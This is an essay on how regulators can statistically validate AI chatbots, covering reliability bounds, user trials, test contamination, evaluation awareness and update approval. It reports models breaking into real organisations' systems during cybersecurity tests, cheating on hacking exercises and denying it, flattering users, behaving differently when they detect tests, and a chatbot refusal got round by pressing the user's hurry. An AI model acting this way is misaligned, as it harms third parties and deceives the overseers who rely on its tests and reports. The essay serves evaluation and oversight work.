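### What engineers learned from aircraft and reactors

Software engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A computer that just met this standard would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of about 114 years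 to see the first failure.

Developers hoped to shorten the wait by fixing each fault they found and extrapolating from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experimental program. They estimated that the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the standard, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why software reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold. The paper also cites data from some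 large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A developer who patches a chatbot after every bad answer should expect a similar slowdown, with the rarest failures taking longest to remove.

Testing time is less of an obstacle for chatbots than for flight computers, which have to process ten or more inputs every second. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system needing only one input a day could be tested to their standard in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. A chatbot developer can run thousands of conversations at once. But users also hold an enormous number of conversations with chatbots, and that number determines how rare a failure has to be.

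In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the problem after 20 years and found that cheap computing now let engineers simulate very long tests. Their main doubts were then whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that judged the results was correct. If there is a 1% chance that a chatbot's grader cannot recognise some kind of dangerous answer, testing another billion conversations will not reduce that chance.

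Regulators approved the aircraft anyway. The civil aviation standard relied on good engineering practice and set no numerical limit for software errors, because its writers had found no method that could confirm one with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini thought this evidence insufficient for the reliability that aircraft needed. Some engineers opposed assigning probabilities to design faults, while others defended the existing rules on the grounds that such reliability could not be proved. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to state the probability and admit how little confidence the evidence supports. This approach is more useful to a regulator because it shows how much of a decision depends on judgement.

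### From 275 million miles to a robotaxi service

Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. The United States had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. Driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years. By the same formula, one death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for that fleet.

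They were more hopeful about more common harms such as injuries and crashes, for which a few million miles without a failure would be enough to show an acceptable rate. Later experience supports this. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million driverless miles. At those rates, Waymo's cars had about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, far too large a difference to be due to chance.

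By September 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 270 million driverless miles (Waymo, 2026). This is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, although any death in those miles would raise the requirement. Waymo accumulated the miles by running a taxi service, so most of the evidence relevant to fatal crashes came after the cars had begun carrying the public. The cars also drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so their record is weak evidence of safety on other roads.

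Waymo estimates that a typical driver covering the 5.4 million miles its cars have driven in Atlanta would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. That driver would still have about a 30% chance of having none, so even a perfect record for Waymo in Atlanta would be weak evidence of safety.

### Using what is already known

A regulator seldom knows nothing about a product before testing begins. As in a Bayesian trial, earlier evidence can count towards the proof, and Littlewood and Strigini show how. In the simplest version of their calculation, the regulator treats earlier evidence as equal to *b* clean conversations. After *n* new conversations without a failure, the 95% limit on the failure rate becomes

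p ≈ 3/(b + n)

With no earlier evidence, *b* is zero and the limit is 3/n, as before. If the regulator credits a chatbot with 2 million failure-free conversations from an earlier version, the developer needs only 1 million new ones to rule out a failure rate above one in a million.

Two-thirds of the proof then depends on the assumption that the earlier conversations are as good evidence about the new version as about the old. The less a developer tests, the more it has to assume. Littlewood and Strigini give an extreme case in which engineers test a program for 1,000 hours. The engineers can claim an even chance that it will run for a million hours without failing only if they essentially believed this before the test.

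A developer might instead argue that all its previous models turned out to be safe. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula for this kind of argument, in which a method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, when nothing else is known, has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time. After ten safe models, that chance is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the eleventh is unsafe. The formula also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, but developers build new models largely to do things the old ones could not.

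Prior knowledge is most useful when engineers can examine how a product works. UpDoc's dose calculation follows fixed rules, so engineers may be able to check the logic and argue that a certain error cannot happen. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini describe this as evidence for the "probability of perfection". If engineers are rightly 99.9% sure that the calculation contains no such error, the chance of ever seeing one is at most 0.1%, however many doses the app calculates. Developers cannot yet interpret a language model's weights well enough to make the same argument about its medical advice.

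### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A newer method is meant to get more information from each test. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that gets a safe answer today may get a dangerous one on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers at Anthropic, therefore estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is how likely it is to produce the dangerous behaviour. These estimates can identify prompts that came close to failing even when there were no failures in the test.

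They then look at how the worst prompts get worse as the set grows. For the ten prompts with the highest probabilities *p*, they compute a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

They extend the line to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst prompt in a typical 100 has a one in 100 million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The chance has risen from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, which halves the exponent. If the exponent halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will produce a dangerous answer one time in 100, and the worst in 100,000 one time in ten. A developer who ran the 1,000 prompts once each would probably have seen nothing wrong.

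Jones and colleagues tested the method on older Claude models, using machine-written requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. About a third of the forecasts were too low, the more dangerous mistake, but a simpler statistical method was too low 72% of the time. The method also gave useful forecasts of how often models given various roles would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

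These experiments mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation. Counting every harmful answer requires sampling each prompt repeatedly. In a smaller experiment that did this, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and predicted with 75% accuracy whether the worst prompt would elicit a harmful answer more than half the time.

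The longest forecasts covered sets of prompts about a thousand times larger than the test. With a test of 1,000 prompts, the forecast would cover a million, which a service with a billion prompts a day would receive in about a minute and a half. A developer could test a million prompts and extrapolate to a billion, but Jones and colleagues could not check forecasts at that scale because the check would need up to a billion prompts.

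The line also depends on only ten points, so a different set of test prompts can change the forecast. The method assumes that the rarest failures are extreme versions of those near the edge of the test set. Littlewood and Strigini warned that software often fails on a specific combination of inputs that is hard to foresee, with no gradual build-up of stress beforehand. If a chatbot gives a lethal dose only when a patient mentions two particular medicines together, and no test prompt mentions both, the ten worst prompts may not reveal the danger. The method is therefore better as an early warning than as proof. A forecast of trouble is a good reason to delay release, but a reassuring forecast should count for less than actually running the number of tests it covers.

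### Testing where failures are likely

Testers can also run fewer tests by concentrating on dangerous subjects. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's conversations concern doses of medicine, and that dangerous dosing advice arises only in those. If 30,000 test conversations about doses produce no dangerous advice, the failure rate among such conversations is below one in 10,000, and the rate across all conversations is below one in a million. Showing the same thing by testing conversations on all subjects would take 100 times as many tests.

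Testing only the dangerous subjects is enough only if dangerous advice doesn't occur elsewhere, but people may also ask about doses while discussing a pet, a novel or a diet. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice in one in 500,000 of the other conversations, the true overall rate is about twice the claimed limit, and the 30,000 tests cannot detect it. A regulator should also ask for a smaller random sample from outside the dangerous subjects, which would at least show whether the developer had defined those subjects badly.

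Other testers search for failures by using software to adjust a prompt until one occurs. Jones and colleagues point out that these searches may find failures that would never occur in practice, and may miss real ones because the testers searched in the wrong place or stopped too soon. Searching is useful for finding faults to fix, but the number of failures found doesn't measure how often the model fails.

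### Attackers do not sample at random

Every rate discussed so far applies to some population of conversations. For ordinary users, that population exists, though it changes over time and testers can only approximate it before release. For example, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks the longer they have it.

Someone trying to make the model misbehave does not choose inputs the way ordinary users do. Suppose a strange string of words makes a chatbot explain how to produce a poison, but would occur by accident only once in a trillion conversations. The danger from ordinary use is negligible. An attacker who finds the string, however, can use it every time, and if the attacker posts it online, thousands of people can use it the same afternoon. The regulator can then no longer rely on the old failure rate, even though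 the model has not changed.

Attackers can succeed without a reliable trick because they can keep trying. If a prompt works one time in a thousand, someone who tries it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This is the same arithmetic as the zero-failure calculation, but here the large number of attempts helps the attacker.

Red teams therefore measure how much effort an attack takes. Suppose skilled testers spend 4,000 hours trying to get past a chatbot's safeguards and fail. If successes came at random, the zero-failure bound would rule out a rate higher than one success per 1,333 hours of such work. A thousand equally skilled attackers could put in that many hours in one morning. The bound also assumes attackers are no more skilled or better equipped than the testers.

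*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that developers must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, but that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. Regulators should at least not let developers combine test results from ordinary use with results from attempted misuse. "One failure in 10 million conversations" is meaningless if half the conversations came from a sample of ordinary users and half from a red team. The developer should report a failure rate for the ordinary users and a record of the red team's effort, skill and methods.

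### Moderate rates and catastrophic harms

This supports the case for bounded products fairly well. UpDoc's maker could check 30,000 spoken glucose readings against what the patient said and, if it found no errors, show that the app gets fewer than one in 10,000 wrong. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

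The maker can add a second barrier to make the system safer, instead of running more tests. Littlewood and Strigini describe a British nuclear guideline under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower failure rate had to add a separate protection system. For UpDoc, a check that caught 99 of every 100 wrong readings would reduce an error rate of one in 10,000 to one in a million, if it failed independently of the voice recorder.

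Independent failures are hard to achieve in software. In experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the combined programs were more reliable than single ones, but much less reliable than they would have been if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. A developer should therefore test a chatbot and its filter together instead of multiplying their separate failure rates.

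Examinations and trials can support claims about fairly common failures, and comparing a chatbot with a median clinician mostly depends on such claims. If clinicians mishandle one case in 50, several thousand test cases can show whether a chatbot does better. Monitoring can measure much lower failure rates, since a large service produces 3 billion conversations in three days, but users bear the harm while the evidence accumulates. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues for accepting some harm of this kind from driverless cars, because cars in wide use would improve faster. The argument is reasonable where the product replaces something more dangerous and each failure is limited, but not where a single failure could kill thousands of people.

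No feasible test is large enough to show that harms of that size are sufficiently rare. Suppose a regulator will accept a one in 1,000 chance per year that a chatbot helps cause a catastrophe. If the chatbot has 365 billion conversations that year, the acceptable risk averages about one in 365 trillion per conversation, and attackers would make that average meaningless anyway. Opponents of approval can fairly say that requiring statistical proof would ban every general model.

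For these harms the developer needs a safety case, and tests can support only some of its steps. For example, if the model fails all 300 attempts at a task essential to an attack, its success rate under those conditions is below about 1%. The regulator would still face a risk that nobody can measure precisely. Littlewood and Strigini thought that whether to accept such a risk was a social and political choice, and that technical evidence should not be stretched to settle it.

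## Do test results hold when people use the system?

A bound such as 3/*n* applies only if the test conversations resemble the ones people will have. Real users may leave out a symptom or ignore good advice. The product on sale may have different settings from the one tested, and its developer may have trained it on questions like those in the test. The model may also behave differently in conversations that look like tests. Running more tests of the same kind does not correct these problems.

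### What gets lost between the model and the user

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's medical ability helps the people who use it. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might suggest.

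The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source. Most of the control group used a search engine or went to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers. The researchers registered their plan in advance, collected the data between August and October 2024, and published the study in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

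The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Conversation between model and user | about 69% |
| User's final answer | less than 34.5% |

Accuracy in naming relevant conditions fell by about 26 percentage points because the models did worse in conversation with users than alone, and by at least 34 more because users did not include the right suggestion in their answers. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the chatbot users. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while their users did so in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

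Transcripts suggest why. In 16 of the 30 that researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and left users to choose among them. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

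Tests without human users did not predict these results. The researchers gave the models 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80% while real users scored below 20%. They also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well in different scenarios from real users. The researchers added both comparisons after registering their plan, so the evidence is a little weaker than for the main result. Still, a company that wants to replace human testers with simulated ones should first have to show that the simulation predicts what people do.

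All three models are now old, and newer ones may generate better questions. The researchers expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. The participants were also reading about an illness rather than experiencing it. A regulator therefore shouldn't use the study's percentages to judge a chatbot released in 2026.

A regulator could, however, require developers to repeat the study. Participants received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, and data collection took less than eight weeks. Two groups of 600 answers give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of eight percentage points. The doctors' time and the computing cost extra, but a large developer could afford the whole study for every major model.

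The study also exposes a weakness in testing with actors, one of the FDA's methods of clinical confirmation. An actor who has learned a patient's symptoms may describe them more fully than a patient would, and doesn't have to decide what to do afterwards. Untrained participants have to describe the symptoms and make that decision, so testers should recruit some and score their decisions. Monitoring only transcripts has a similar limitation. In Bean and colleagues' study, a relevant condition appeared in the transcripts about twice as often as users reported one. A safety case for a medical chatbot therefore needs evidence that the advice is good and that it leads to good decisions.

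Users can also get around a chatbot safeguard that would appear to work in a one-question test. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York, and all five declined. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's story, four of them produced lists of candidates after two or three prompts. NPR got around most of the refusals by saying the user was "in a hurry".

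### The tested product and the one on sale

Most developers offer the same model in several versions. The public uses a website or app, while other companies connect their software to the model through an application programming interface (API). The versions can differ in their standing instructions, filters and access to web search. Testers often prefer the API because they can send it thousands of questions automatically.

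A dispute over AI answers about the midterms shows how this can cast doubt on a result. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven AI platforms tested on questions that voters commonly type into Google. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, as was one in ten of ChatGPT's.

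Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers had done part of their work through its API. According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofit said it had checked internally and found Claude's API and web answers comparable. Anthropic's objection is plausible but speculative, and outsiders can't easily verify an internal check. A regulator could have resolved the dispute by putting the same questions to both versions on the same day and having someone grade the answers without knowing their source.

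Test results could depend on whether a model can search the web. In Anthropic's own tests, two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. But API customers decide whether to make search available, and a model without it may give a registration deadline from an earlier election.

The same argument arose in 2024, after the news organisation Proof News found inaccurate election answers from five models tested through their APIs. Meta and Google replied that their consumer products would do better. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes a retest of six questions on the consumer versions. Meta AI and Gemini gave stock replies that directed people elsewhere and contained no errors. ChatGPT and Claude gave some better answers, but neither sent voters to the voting information sites that their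 developers had promised to use. The API test had missed protection that Meta and Google provided in their consumer products, but relying on OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements would also have been misleading, because the promised protection was not yet working.

The retest was small and came a month or more after the first test. It also compared GPT-4 through the API with the older GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT, so it can't show how much difference the settings made. But it supports testing the finished product, as the FDA proposes for medical devices. Trials should also use the finished product. Bean and colleagues reached all three models through APIs, so their results may not apply exactly to ChatGPT as the public used it.

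Testers sometimes have good reason to remove the safeguards, to learn what a model could do for someone who got past them. A developer should report results with and without the safeguards and say which claim in its safety case each result supports. It should also list the instructions, filters, tools and default settings used in each test. Monitoring the product in use avoids much of the difference between the tested system and the one people use, but its results also apply only to the settings users had at the time.

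### Training towards the test

A model may have seen a test's questions during training, a problem called benchmark contamination. If it has memorised the answers to 300 of 1,000 questions and can work out 70% of the rest, it will score 79%, but it would score 70% on new questions of the same difficulty. Testers can estimate the inflation by writing new questions and comparing the two scores. Bean and colleagues wrote their own scenarios partly to avoid this problem.

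A developer can inflate a test score even if no test questions leak into the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) describes several attempts to reduce misbehaviour in older Claude models. Training on cases resembling one of the tests improved scores on that test but not results on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a different task from the one tested, reduced its own misbehaviour on the same test to about zero. Two models could therefore get similar test scores after very different training, and only one might behave better outside the test.

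Regulators should therefore ask developers whether they trained the model on cases like those in the test, and whether the test questions leaked. They should also keep some tests hidden and vary the situations in them, because new wording alone will not expose a model that has learned to handle only one kind of case. Hidden tests become less reliable with reuse, as the scan reader's test set would, so regulators would have to replace them regularly.

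Trials are harder to game this way because no list of answers contains the participants' health or exam results. A developer can still improve an outcome such as satisfaction by training the model to please users. Monitoring has a similar weakness if the developer also trains the model against the software that looks for bad replies. The model may learn to avoid the phrases that the software detects while still giving bad advice.

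### When the model can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Clues include tidy wording, an implausible scenario or an obvious incentive to misbehave. Researchers measure this ability in three main ways.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large American developers did best in its family. These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which may differ from what it considers on its own during a task.

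They can also read the model's written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. Such figures are minimums, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

The remaining method is to look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models and found that all six represented test prompts differently from ordinary ones. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes results from internal readouts in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with between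 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that the system card gives little information about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A regulator would need that information to know how far to discount the audit.

Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure. By the formula in the previous section, its failure rate should be below one in 1,000. But if it recognised 80% of these cases as tests and would always behave well in those, only the other 600 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the limit rises to one in 200. If it recognised them all, the tests provide no such evidence.

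Research on how awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is recent, and the results differ. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in a situation designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured "agent behaviour". The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used one situation, and peralice calls it very tentative.

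In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real tasks. They found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. A false description of the test's purpose moved the results the opposite way from a true one.

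The two studies may be compatible, because peralice's added line also hinted at what the test measured. If so, hiding a test's purpose may matter more than hiding the fact that it is a test. In that case, regulators also couldn't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, since some tests may make a model look safer than it is and others less safe.

### Mistaking the real world for a test

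In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository used by Python programmers. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence without the preceding task, they were much more likely to identify the surroundings as real. Anthropic also re-ran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the environment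 was real, but the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic first suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It now describes their reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let them continue the task. On either account, the models treated the real world as a test and behaved badly, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe.

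Repeating the incident in a simulation only partly shows how newer models would behave. In one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real world.

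It is sensible for a regulator to count bad behaviour in simulated tests, even if the developer argues that nobody was at risk, because the developer has the burden of proof and can investigate further if it thinks the result is misleading. Britain's AISI investigated an incident in its own testing in which Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated repeats the model frequently attacked even where it said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

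Monitoring can fail for the same reason as the tests. Anthropic found that monitoring software that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the software to classify the behaviour as causing no real harm. The company's live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that models' visible reasoning is becoming weaker evidence in general. A safety case that relies on a model's good character should not depend mainly on what the model writes about its own motives.

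### Checking tests against real use

Developers can directly measure the gap between test results and real use, as OpenAI has started to do. They would compare how often a model respects a restriction in a test with how often it respects similar restrictions in real tasks. A regulator could ask for this comparison for earlier products before relying on the developer's tests of a new one. If the earlier tests had overstated how often models respected restrictions, the developer would need a wider safety margin or a better test.

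Testers can also make tests more realistic by taking a real conversation, removing the last few messages and having the new model continue from there. This works only if the developer already has suitable conversations and permission to use them. Li and colleagues found that such conversations still carried traces of the model that wrote the original, even after testers replaced nine messages. Realistic tests should be harder to recognise as tests, but a regulator can't assume they are unrecognisable.

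Developers can then check the prediction through a staged release, which starts with a limited number of people. Bean and colleagues similarly recommend testing medical chatbots under more realistic conditions only after they succeed with written scenarios. For a larger product, the developer might release a model to 1% of users and have reviewers read a random sample of conversations before expanding the release.

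If the tests predicted bad advice in one conversation in 1,000 but the true rate was one in 200, reviewers who read 2,000 conversations would expect to find about ten bad ones instead of two. On a service with a billion conversations a day, using the system in 1% of them for a week would still produce 350,000 conversations with bad advice, compared with 35 million in a week of full release. The argument for staged release rests mostly on calculations like these, while a randomised study supports testing with real users.

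Like other monitoring, staged release suits limited harms that reviewers can recognise, such as bad advice about a rash or a registration deadline. Before release, regulators still need evidence that a model will refuse to help with a biological attack.

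## Does evidence about one version support the next?

Even if a developer's tests predict real use well, they cover only the version tested. Developers replace their models every few months and adjust them in between, so a regulator must decide how much of the old evidence still counts after each change. A regulator that accepts a predetermined change control plan assumes that most of it does. If that assumption is wrong, every version needs its own examination, trial or safety case.

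### Small losses that add up

Makers usually compare an update with its predecessor by a non-inferiority test. The maker and the regulator agree a margin, the largest loss they will accept, and the update passes if

lower 95% limit of (new score − old score) > −margin

Suppose the old version of a chatbot gives the right advice in 90% of 2,000 test cases and the new version does so in 89% of another 2,000. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points worse to 0.9 points better. The update passes if the margin, meaning the largest acceptable loss, is three points, but fails if it is two. Although the estimated loss is only one point, the test is too small to rule out a loss of more than two.

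Some margin is necessary, since no test can prove that two versions are exactly equal. But small losses can add up when each update is compared only with the version before it. If the margin is three percentage points, ten updates that each lose two points would all be within it, yet together they would lower the chatbot's accuracy from 90% to 70%. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep". It can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved.

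Chance makes this problem worse, because a test at this confidence level wrongly passes about 2.5% of updates that lose slightly more than the margin. A developer who submits 20 such updates has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. A software company can propose 20 updates in a year, whereas few drug companies could run 20 trials of slightly worse drugs.

### Six ways to approve updates

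*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates what happens when a regulator lets a company approve its own updates by a fixed rule. At each step, the company proposes a new version of a program that detects a disease. An update is acceptable if its sensitivity or specificity is higher than the older version's and neither is more than five points lower.

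They compared six rules. One approved every proposed update, and another approved none. Two compared each proposal with a single version, either the original or the latest one approved. The last two compared it with every version approved so far and also limited the total chance of error. The table shows the program's sensitivity in three of the simulations. It includes only one of the last two rules because they performed alike.

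| Rule | Proposals slowly get worse (at the end) | Proposals improve, then rise and fall (at the end) | Each proposal is much better (average over the run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, ration error | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

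In the first simulation, the company made each proposal 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. About nine of these updates passed a rule that considered only the latest version, and the program lost about seven points on both measures.

Comparing each update with the original prevented that, but the rule failed in the second simulation. Once the program had improved well beyond the original, the company could give up most of the improvement and still beat the original. The rule approved about 42 updates, many of them worse than versions patients already had. A regulator should therefore not let a chatbot developer keep measuring its 2028 model against the one approved in 2026.

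The rationed rules did well in both. They allowed an average of no more than 0.2 wrong approvals in any 15 consecutive steps. Each test uses up part of that allowance, and the company gets it back when the test drops out of the 15-step window. Feng and colleagues did not set a single allowance for the whole life of the product, because it would eventually run out and the company could then approve almost nothing, however good. Because the rules were cautious, patients waited longer for real improvements, as the last column shows.

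These results assume that patients stay the same over time. Feng and colleagues also simulated a population that changed so that different versions took turns being better. There, a rationed rule did worse on average than never updating (68.7% against 71.2%). A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), confirms that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data stay alike throughout. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts carry out a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic rule. This is sensible for a scan reader, but a chatbot's users and uses change faster, so its full reviews should probably come at least once a year.

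### The behaviour that nobody measured

A new version of a chatbot can match the old one on every test score and still be worse at something the tests don't measure. This is less of a problem for AI systems that read medical scans, because sensitivity and specificity measure most of what matters about their performance.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o overly flattering, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The company had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. This one combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but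 none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

A non-inferiority test against every earlier version would not have stopped this update, because nobody had scored it or the earlier versions for sycophancy. OpenAI later suspected that the combination of changes was at fault, so assessing their combined effect, as the FDA asks makers to do in its guidance on change control plans, might have stopped it. The company might also have stopped it by treating the expert testers' unease as a reason to delay. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and be willing to block a release based on such impressions.

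A regulator also cannot assume that newer models behave better. Britain's AISI gave five models hacking exercises with rules about what they could attack and where they could look for answers. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five broke the rules at least once and that most did not admit it when asked. A Chinese account of the same study, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 attempts (14.1%), GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%).

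Suppose a regulator had approved GPT-5.5 and allowed its successor to cheat up to five percentage points more often. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated 1.3 points more often than GPT-5.5, with a confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 5.4 points more. It would narrowly fail because the interval extends past five points. The newer model may be no worse, but 475 attempts per model are too few to show that. AISI thought that cheating depended heavily on how a model was trained, not only on how capable it was. If so, a new training method is a reason to repeat the tests even when the model's abilities have hardly changed.

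The differences can be much larger. The security company Gray Swan publishes results from its own safety tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including how often models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. For example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

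Neon is not an update of Flash, Google's name for its faster and cheaper models, and the difference between them could come from size, training or both. But a regulator who had approved one Google model and relied on the company's reputation for the other could have been badly wrong. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from the same generation as Neon, cheated in 18.6% of runs. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were similar, at 0.8% and 1.1%. Related models sometimes behave alike, but only testing both could have shown which pairs do. The test has only 25 scenarios, so the smaller gaps may not hold up on a different set.

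### Changes without a new model

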